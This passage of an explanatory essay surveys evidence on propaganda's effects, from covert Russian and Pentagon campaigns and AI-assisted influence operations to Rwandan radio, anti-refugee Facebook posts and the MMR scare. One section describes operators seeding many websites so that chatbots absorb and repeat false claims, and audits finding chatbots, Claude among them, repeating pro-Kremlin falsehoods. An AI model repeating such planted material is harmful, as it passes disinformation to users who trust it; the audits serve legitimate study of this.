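Neither study randomly assigned exposure. Strong Republicans who were already certain to vote for Donald Trump also had little room to move in his direction. The 2016 study couldn't detect a very small effect, either. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by a combined 78,000 votes out of about 14 million, so a switch by about 39,000 well-placed voters, or 0.28 percent of the total, would have changed the result. The margin of error on a simple percentage from 1,500 people is about 2.5 points. Following the same people over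 time makes the estimates more precise, but not nearly precise enough to rule out an effect of that size.

The study also left out Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was very active, and the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats that year. The emails were genuine, and American journalists covered them for weeks. If any part of the Russian effort influenced the election, the emails are more likely to have done so than the tweets, because they reached people who would never have followed a Russian account. But nobody has a good estimate of their effect either.

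### The Pentagon's campaign in the Philippines

Democracies run such operations too. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the American military began a secret campaign against Chinese medical aid in the Philippines in 2020. Fake accounts posing as Filipinos disparaged Chinese masks and test kits, then Sinovac, the Chinese vaccine that would be the first available in the country. Many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it used fake accounts to tell Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine.

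The operators built on the distrust many Filipinos already felt towards China over its claims in the South China Sea. One senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud", according to the news programme Democracy Now! Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* recounts that Donald Trump's defence secretary approved the programme and the Biden administration ended it in 2021. Weeks after the investigation appeared, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government.

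Reuters found at least 300 of the accounts on X. No public estimate exists of how many Filipinos saw their posts or how many refused a vaccine because of them. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University and the analysis firm Graphika examined a related set of covert pro-American accounts, aimed mainly at the Middle East and Central Asia. Tweets from those accounts received about half a like on average.

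By June 2021 only about 2 percent of Filipinos were fully vaccinated against Covid, but the country was short of vaccines. Filipinos had also lost confidence in vaccination after the government suspended a dengue vaccine in 2017 because it could make the disease worse in some children. In one set of surveys, the share who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018. A Brazilian trial, widely reported in January 2021, found that Sinovac's vaccine was only about 50 percent effective. The American campaign may have made this distrust worse, but it can't have created most of it.

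### What AI has changed

AI has made covert propaganda much cheaper to produce. The US Justice Department (2024) announced action against 968 accounts in a Russian network that used AI to run fake social-media profiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in rural Bangladesh whose software used Claude, the company's AI model, to write at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories. It also describes a French advertising agency that published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Operators now use AI for many kinds of office work too. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score staff and to write job contracts that required loyalty to Russia.

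Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve the problem of finding an audience. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who produced seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts, with views ranging from 57 to over 150,000.

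The successful account had more than 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the other's 827, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The difference in followers therefore accounts for most of the gap in views, although the successful account also got three or four times as many views per follower.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to 6. Ratings from their 2026 reports and from coverage of them include:

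| Operation | What it did | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons from fake accounts | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | 8,913 articles, with over 250 fake commenters | Little engagement | 2 |
| Russian-run "International Burke Institute" | Fake think tank with copied research | Few views, but 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
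| Russian campaign in Africa | Articles by an invented expert | Published on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts and news for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |
| Iranian false journalists | Almost 100 articles under seven names | About a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Front organisation and forged documents | Press coverage in several countries | 5 |

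The details come from Anthropic, two OpenAI reports from 2026 (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*), and press accounts of a later OpenAI report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The operations with the highest ratings reached people through real media, as the KGB had. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors, and that one outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' social-media comments attracted little attention.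 Nimmo's distinction between writing and distribution is therefore a bit too sharp, because AI can help with distribution by improving an article's English enough to get it past an editor.

In the Latin American case, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators had also set up a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

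The scale measures how far content spread, so even that rating of 5 doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about Ukraine. None of these reports measured beliefs before and after the campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

A large budget doesn't guarantee an audience either. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a programme with 300 operators in one province alone. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without its help, but none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

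The companies' reports are probably unrepresentative of covert operations in general. They cover only the operators that the companies caught, some before they had built an audience. A skilled operator may escape notice or run a model on their own computers. Operations can also do harm without persuading the public. By its own description, the same Chinese programme smeared dissidents, faked one man's obituary and filed thousands of false complaints to get another's account restricted. X did restrict that account, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason.

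### Planting stories for chatbots to repeat

Many people now ask chatbots questions, so covert influence operators may try to influence the answers. Chatbots learn from text on the internet and often search the web before replying, so someone who publishes the same claim on hundreds of sites might get it into the training data or the search results. Users would then hear the claim from a source they trust.

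The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone visits them, so researchers suspect they are meant to be processed by software rather than read by people. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found that about 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often to rebut them. Most of these references appeared in answers to obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered.

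*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a newer NewsGuard audit, found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15 percent of tests that imitated typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. In seven earlier audits, Claude cited such sources in 4 percent of similar tests.

The questions in these audits are specifically about known falsehoods, so the 15 percent isn't the error rate for ordinary questions about Russia. The audits also can't show that anyone planted the material for chatbots to find, because state media publish for human readers and a chatbot that searches carelessly will pick up their articles anyway. If planting material for chatbots does work, it would be a cheap way to influence people.

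### Whether exposure helps the operators

Facebook's security staff used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to make people believe that an operation is more powerful than it is. On the eve of the 2018 American midterm elections, a website that claimed to represent the Internet Research Agency said that the agency controlled thousands of fake accounts and had already decided the result. The website offered no evidence, but none was needed if the aim was to make Americans doubt their elections. Press coverage of a real but weak operation might have the same effect.

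The operators have reasons to exaggerate their impact. The Russians in the Latin American case used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Documents leaked in 2024 from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, showed its staff collecting Western articles about their work as evidence of success. The political scientist Thomas Rid concluded that anxious Western coverage had given the contractor its biggest boost.

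Exaggerating the effect of covert influence can have serious consequences. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, two days after the government released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The court also cited undeclared campaign spending. The ruling voided millions of votes, although nobody had measured how many the TikTok campaign had won.

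Exposing an influence operation can also discredit people who sincerely hold the opinions it promotes. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI described in June 2026 complained that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about it. OpenAI acknowledged that the concern was real and that the posts had gone almost unnoticed. But OpenAI depends on data centres, and its report makes it easier to dismiss people who oppose them as dupes of China.

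The risk that exposure will backfire is not a good reason to keep these operations secret. American publicity and pressure helped end Soviet promotion of the AIDS story, and a tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. The evidence that exposure backfires is mostly anecdotal, and investigators can avoid much of the danger by publishing audience figures when they expose a deception, as OpenAI did when it reported the four views.

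### Cognitive warfare

Military writers, particularly at NATO and in China, increasingly describe these activities as "cognitive warfare" or operations in the "cognitive domain". Definitions vary but usually cover peacetime as well as war, and a country's own population as well as the enemy's. Advocates of the concept say the target is how people think, including their ability to trust institutions or agree on basic facts, not just what they believe about a particular subject.

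An influence operation could make people trust elections less without changing anyone's vote, and a study of attitudes to candidates would miss this effect. But calling an operation cognitive warfare doesn't show that it reduced trust. Researchers would still need to measure that.

The term "cognitive warfare" doesn't identify a new method either. Anthropic found people working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies who used it for their own programme, which one of them ran from a command room in a seminary in Mashhad. They had Claude write manuals and invent personas, disguised official statements as independent opinion, and attributed false claims to Western research institutes. Apart from the software, all of these methods were familiar to the KGB in the 1980s.

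Some writers also include drugs or devices that act directly on the brain, which don't work by persuasion. A government that sees its citizens' minds as a battlefield can easily come to see its critics as the enemy. The Iranian operations aimed much of their material at Iranians, and their targets included Iran's persecuted Bahá'í minority.

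## Harm to people who never took part in the exchange

Iranian propaganda against the Bahá'ís can harm a Bahá'í family that has never seen any of it, because their neighbours and local officials may have seen it. The family are outsiders, meaning people who neither sent nor received the message. Because the message never reaches outsiders, it can't change their beliefs and must affect them in some other way.

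People who receive a message may pass it on to outsiders, or attack outsiders because of it. The message may also damage something outsiders depend on, such as a community's immunity to a disease or the fairness of a court.

### Passing a message on

When Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied American voters in the 1940s, many said they had learned about the campaign from other people rather than from radio or newspapers. The researchers suggested that ideas flow in two steps, first from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow the news closely, then from these leaders to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. The leaders were mostly ordinary friends and relatives, and a woman might influence which films people saw but not their politics. The evidence depended on people remembering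 correctly who had influenced them.

*Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* (2023), an essay by trevor on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to propaganda. It argues that propagandists really aim to create "human conduits", people who adopt a message and repeat it to their friends. People trust friends more than posters or broadcasts, and a clever conduit may also improve the argument. The essay includes no measurements, but covert operators rely on the same idea when they get trusted people to repeat their stories.

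How much relay adds depends on how many people each convert converts. If a message convinces N people directly, and each convert convinces r others on average, the total is

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1

With 1,000 direct converts, the total is 1,250 if r is 0.2, 2,000 if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the message keeps spreading until too few people are left who would accept it.

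*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test of relayed influence, run on Facebook on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with photographs of up to six friends who had pressed a button to report voting. About 611,000 users saw the reminder without photographs, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers then checked the voting records of 6.3 million users.

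The reminder without photographs had no effect on turnout. The version with friends' faces raised it by 0.39 percentage points, and people were also more likely to vote if a close friend had received that version. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election:

| Result | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of receiving the message (points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
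| Effect of each close friend receiving it (points) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Average number of close friends | 10 | 5 |
| Extra votes from direct effects | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes from friends' influence | 280,000 | 180,000 |

Friends' influence therefore produced between two and five times as many votes as the message did directly. Each friend had a small effect, but people have several close friends. Facebook friends who rarely interacted had no detectable effect on each other's voting. In 2012, automatic posts telling users that a friend had voted didn't spread the effect, so much of the influence may have come from conversations away from Facebook.

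These estimates are less certain than the size of the experiments suggests, because the control groups were small and the effects were tiny. In 2010, chance alone could have produced a friend effect of up to about 0.17 points, not far below the measured 0.22. In 2012, the direct effect was distinguishable from chance only after the researchers accounted for people's earlier voting.

The experiments also provide little evidence about people who never saw the message themselves. About 98 percent of the users in the 2010 experiment received the version with faces, so nearly everyone whom a friend influenced had also seen the message. The friend may have reinforced the message rather than passed it to someone new.

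A reminder to vote is also unusually easy to pass on, since few people object to it. People may be more reluctant to repeat a doubtful claim, as participants' answers about what they would post suggested in the conspiracy-theory experiments with AI. People who pass on a message also help a campaign only if they know others who don't already agree with it. In the 2019 British election, Labour's videos and memes drew millions of views, but the party had its worst result since the 1930s. A review of the defeat found that Labour's online supporters had spent too much time talking to each other (Walsh, 2024, *Digital campaigning is a huge part of elections now*).

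### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Outsiders are in much greater danger when a message encourages people to attack them. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, along with many Hutus who opposed the killing.

The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It also made clear that the authorities would not punish killers, and that Hutus who refused to join in might be treated as accomplices of the enemy. Someone could act on this information without hating Tutsis more than before.

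*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. Listeners may already have hated Tutsis, and the station may have put its transmitters where it expected support, so simply comparing listeners with non-listeners, or one region with another, wouldn't reliably show its effect.

Rwanda's hills offered a way to isolate the effect of the broadcasts. If a hill blocks the signal to one of two neighbouring villages at the same height and distance from a transmitter, any difference in violence should come from the broadcasts, as long as the villages are otherwise alike. Yanagizawa-Drott used maps and engineering software to predict reception in 1,065 villages, and compared villages within the same district while adjusting for their height, terrain and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later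 prosecuted.

He found that full coverage raised participation by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. Most villages had little coverage, so the national effect was smaller. He attributed about 51,000 of the 510,000 prosecutions, or 10 percent, to the station. Coverage by Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered and not just access to radio.

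RTLM accounted for an estimated 29 percent of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 6.5 percent of violence by other civilians. Of the estimated 22,000 prosecutions for organised violence attributable to RTLM, about 16,000 came from the effect of coverage in neighbouring villages. Militias travelled between villages and recruited as they went, so a Tutsi family could die because of a broadcast that neither they nor their killers had heard. But the estimate of this neighbouring-village effect is imprecise, and the true effect could be about a quarter as large.

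Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, argues that radio mattered much less in the Rwandan genocide than is commonly assumed. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, 85 percent said it had not, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards.

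Straus's survey conflicts with the 10 percent estimate less than it seems to. If 85 percent of perpetrators said radio didn't lead them to kill, 15 percent said it did. A man whose neighbour recruited him could also truthfully say radio hadn't influenced him, even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. But some perpetrators may have blamed radio or the authorities to excuse themselves.

Straus does accept that RTLM had some effect. In and around the capital, Kigali, it broadcast the names and locations of people whom attackers then targeted. Perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence, although they may have been more violent to begin with. In *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019), he again concluded that radio had marginal effects and was not the main cause of the genocide.

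Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that a village's radio signal is a poor measure of how many villagers listened. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in each other's homes, and probably while farming hillsides where reception was better. One militia member, whose village might be counted as having almost no coverage, spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

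Random errors in using the signal to measure listening would usually make the station's effect look too small, so this objection doesn't by itself explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found an effect. Danning's other test, which is more damaging, checked how well the statistical model predicted which of two villages had more prosecutions. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time with radio coverage included and 64.5 percent without it. A real effect can be too small to improve such predictions, but one that accounts for a tenth of all participation might be expected to improve them a little.

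In the newest study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they describe as more accurate measures of both coverage and participation. Violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They suggest the broadcasts helped form the groups that started the killing. Their results make the 10 percent figure doubtful, but an earlier start could still have caused many deaths by leaving people less time to escape.

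Radio can also protect outsiders. *The Reach of Radio* used the same kind of variation in reception to study broadcasts urging fighters to desert the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa. The broadcasts increased defections and reduced violence against civilians, though the remaining rebels looted more to survive.

### Why existing hostility matters

In 2015, Maja Adena and colleagues studied radio in Nazi Germany by comparing places with different signal strengths. According to Danning, Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews to the authorities and more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced both in places where antisemitism had historically been low.

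Deutsche Welle's *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes* describes a trainee firefighter who tried to burn down a refugee centre in the German town of Altena. Police found that he had been reading anti-refugee material on Facebook, but he may have sought it out because he already hated refugees.

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tested whether Facebook posts about refugees caused attacks on them, using 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds of the incidents were property damage to refugee homes, and they also included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. The researchers counted how many posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, mentioned refugees each week. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose most in towns where more people used the page.

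Those towns might have been more hostile to refugees to begin with, or a news story about refugees could have caused both the posts and the attacks. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at times when Facebook or a town's internet connection failed. An outage stops people from using Facebook but doesn't change how many refugees live in a town or what its residents think of them. If posts help to cause attacks, the link between the two should weaken during an outage, and they found that it disappeared.

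The link was also weaker when other news, such as the 2016 European football championship, competed for attention. It remained when the researchers measured Facebook use by how many people interacted with the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread whose fans have no obvious political leaning.

The local internet outages provide less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Severe outages affected only about one in every 1,600 combinations of town and week, or roughly 310 in total. At the average rate of attacks, we would expect only about two attacks across these 310 combinations even if the internet had worked normally. The eight nationwide Facebook outages are more informative because they affected every town at once, and eight ordinary weeks would include about 240 attacks. But with only eight outages, anything else unusual about those weeks could distort the result.

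Müller and Schwarz think Facebook can push people who are already hostile into acting, but they don't claim that it creates hatred "out of thin air". The published version of their study, *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021), adds that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) supports this explanation with evidence from a German law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal content. After the law passed, anti-refugee crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

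### How a small average effect can do great harm

Suppose people's readiness to attack a minority follows a bell curve, and only people above a certain point on it act. In a fairly tolerant place that point might be three standard deviations above the average, and in a hostile place only two. A message then moves everyone by a tenth of a standard deviation, about the usual effect of an article or advertisement in Coppock's experiments:

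| Place | Attackers per million before | Attackers per million after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly tolerant | 1,350 | 1,866 | 516 |
| Hostile | 22,750 | 28,717 | 5,967 |

The average person has barely changed in either place, and a survey would need thousands of people to detect the change. But the tolerant place has 38 percent more attackers, and the hostile place gains nearly 12 times as many attackers as the tolerant one does. These figures are only an illustration, because real audiences don't all move by the same amount, and Adena and colleagues found that some may move the other way. They show why a small average effect on attitudes is little reassurance about violence.

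Recruitment can make the average even more misleading. Straus had found earlier that groups of attackers in Rwanda averaged 116 people. If a broadcast persuaded only the man who assembled such a group, it would have directly persuaded less than 1 percent of the attackers, but the attack might not have happened without the broadcast.

In an election, by contrast, a sender usually has to persuade enough people to overcome a margin of thousands of votes, and opponents can offset those votes by winning over others. Persuading one person not to commit arson doesn't undo an attack by another, so we can't use the small effects found in campaign experiments to judge how dangerous a message is to the people it is directed against.

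The argument implies that researchers who want to measure the danger should count attacks, as Müller and Schwarz did, instead of relying on changes in average opinion. It doesn't show that any particular message caused violence. Most people who read hateful posts never attack anyone, and those who do usually have other reasons as well.

### Disease after a vaccine scare

A false message can harm outsiders even if nobody intends it. In 1997 the *South Wales Evening Post*, a Swansea newspaper, ran a series of stories about parents who believed that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had harmed their children. Vaccination fell by about 14 percent in the newspaper's area, compared with 2 percent in the rest of Wales. The following year the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper on 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Later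 research on far more children found no link, but by 2003–04 only about 80 percent of two-year-olds in England had received the vaccine, down from 92 percent in the mid-1990s.

Measles spreads so easily that small changes in vaccination matter a great deal. If one case would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, the number it infects in a partly immune population is

15 × (1 − share immune)

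With 95 percent immune, each case infects an average of 0.75 others. By the formula for relayed messages, one imported case leads to an average of four cases in all, and the outbreak dies out. With 90 percent immune, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows, and with 80 percent immune, each infects three. A scare that persuades one parent in 20 can therefore make the difference between a few cases and an epidemic, although it takes years of missed vaccinations to lower immunity across a population.

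Between November 2012 and July 2013, the Swansea area had about 1,200 suspected cases of measles, many of them in teenagers who had been due for vaccination during the scare. Eighty-eight people went to hospital and a 25-year-old man died. He would have been about nine when the newspaper ran its stories, so they could not have affected whether he got his first dose at the usual age.

The children whose parents refused the vaccine were outsiders too, since they had no say in the decision. So were babies too young for vaccination and people whose immune systems were too weak for it. The comparison with the rest of Wales makes it likely that the stories reduced vaccination. But nobody can say how many of the cases 15 years later were due to the stories, because the national scare also contributed and parents had years to catch up on missed doses. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines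 in the Philippines created a similar danger.

### When institutions act on a false accusation

An accusation may need to convince only a few people if they have the power to arrest someone. In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool, had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, naming Buckey as a suspect and asking parents to question their children. Most of these families had not heard about the accusation before. Interviewers then questioned hundreds of children, some of whom described secret tunnels and animal sacrifices.

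Prosecutors charged seven people, then dropped the charges against five of them for lack of evidence. Buckey spent five years in jail without a conviction. In 1990 a jury acquitted his mother on all charges and Buckey on most of his. A second jury couldn't agree on the rest, and prosecutors dropped them.

In 1998, the psychologist Sena Garven and colleagues tested the interviewers' methods on children aged three to six who had met a visitor in their classroom. Children who were told what others had supposedly said, and praised for agreeing, accepted 58 percent of false claims about the visitor, compared with 17 percent among those who were only asked leading questions. The interviewers' methods had therefore probably produced much of the evidence that investigators took as confirmation.

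The number of children who made accusations was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because many had answered similar questions from the same interviewers. Courts can filter information better than individuals do, as Sperber and colleagues argue, and the juries eventually did so here. But an institution can do serious harm before it discovers its mistake. In a dictatorship, officials may not want to discover the mistake. In Nazi Germany, a denunciation could be fatal whether or not it was true.

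### What the law prohibits

The 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement" to genocide a crime whether or not anybody acts on it, so courts don't have to settle how many killings a broadcast caused. To convict, they must find that the speaker called for genocide in terms the audience would understand, and intended it to happen. Instigating genocide is a separate offence, which requires proof that the words contributed substantially to the crime.

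In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor, Hassan Ngeze, of genocide and incitement. According to Straus, it was the first international court to convict people from the media of inciting genocide since the Nuremberg trial of Julius Streicher, the publisher of *Der Stürmer*.

In 2007 appeal judges overturned several of the convictions and reduced Nahimana's sentence from life to 30 years. They upheld his conviction for incitement because he had failed to stop RTLM's staff from calling for killings after 6 April 1994, when the president's death set off the genocide. They did not uphold it for earlier broadcasts, because the offence covers only direct calls for genocide. Broadcasts that stir up hatred may prepare an audience for violence without making such a call.

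American law also protects most hateful speech, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. Danning worked for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, when he criticised the evidence on RTLM. But in his summary for the group, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, he says that broadcasts telling killers where to find victims would almost certainly count as unlawful incitement in the United States.

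Punishing broadcasters afterwards doesn't protect their victims. During the genocide, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam the radio station RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott reports that the US Defense Department estimated the cost at about $4 million, and that opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. The State Department decided against jamming. Even if RTLM caused only a small fraction of the violence he attributes to it, jamming it would have cost little relative to the number of lives it might have saved.

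A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions separately prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, of violating this ban because his forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

The ban covers threats as well as attacks, so a leaflet threatening to massacre a town could break it. But the same treaty requires armies, when circumstances permit, to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them. A leaflet telling people to leave before a bombing may frighten them just as much, but it is lawful if its purpose is to get them to safety. Ordinary propaganda meant to lower morale is also lawful. A false rumour that causes panic without threatening violence probably falls outside the ban, even if the panic kills people.

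The law addresses harm through disease much less, because one person's illness is hard to trace to another's words, and the speaker may believe what they said. British regulators took away Wakefield's medical licence in 2010 for dishonesty and for his treatment of the children in his research. Nobody has charged him over the measles cases that followed.
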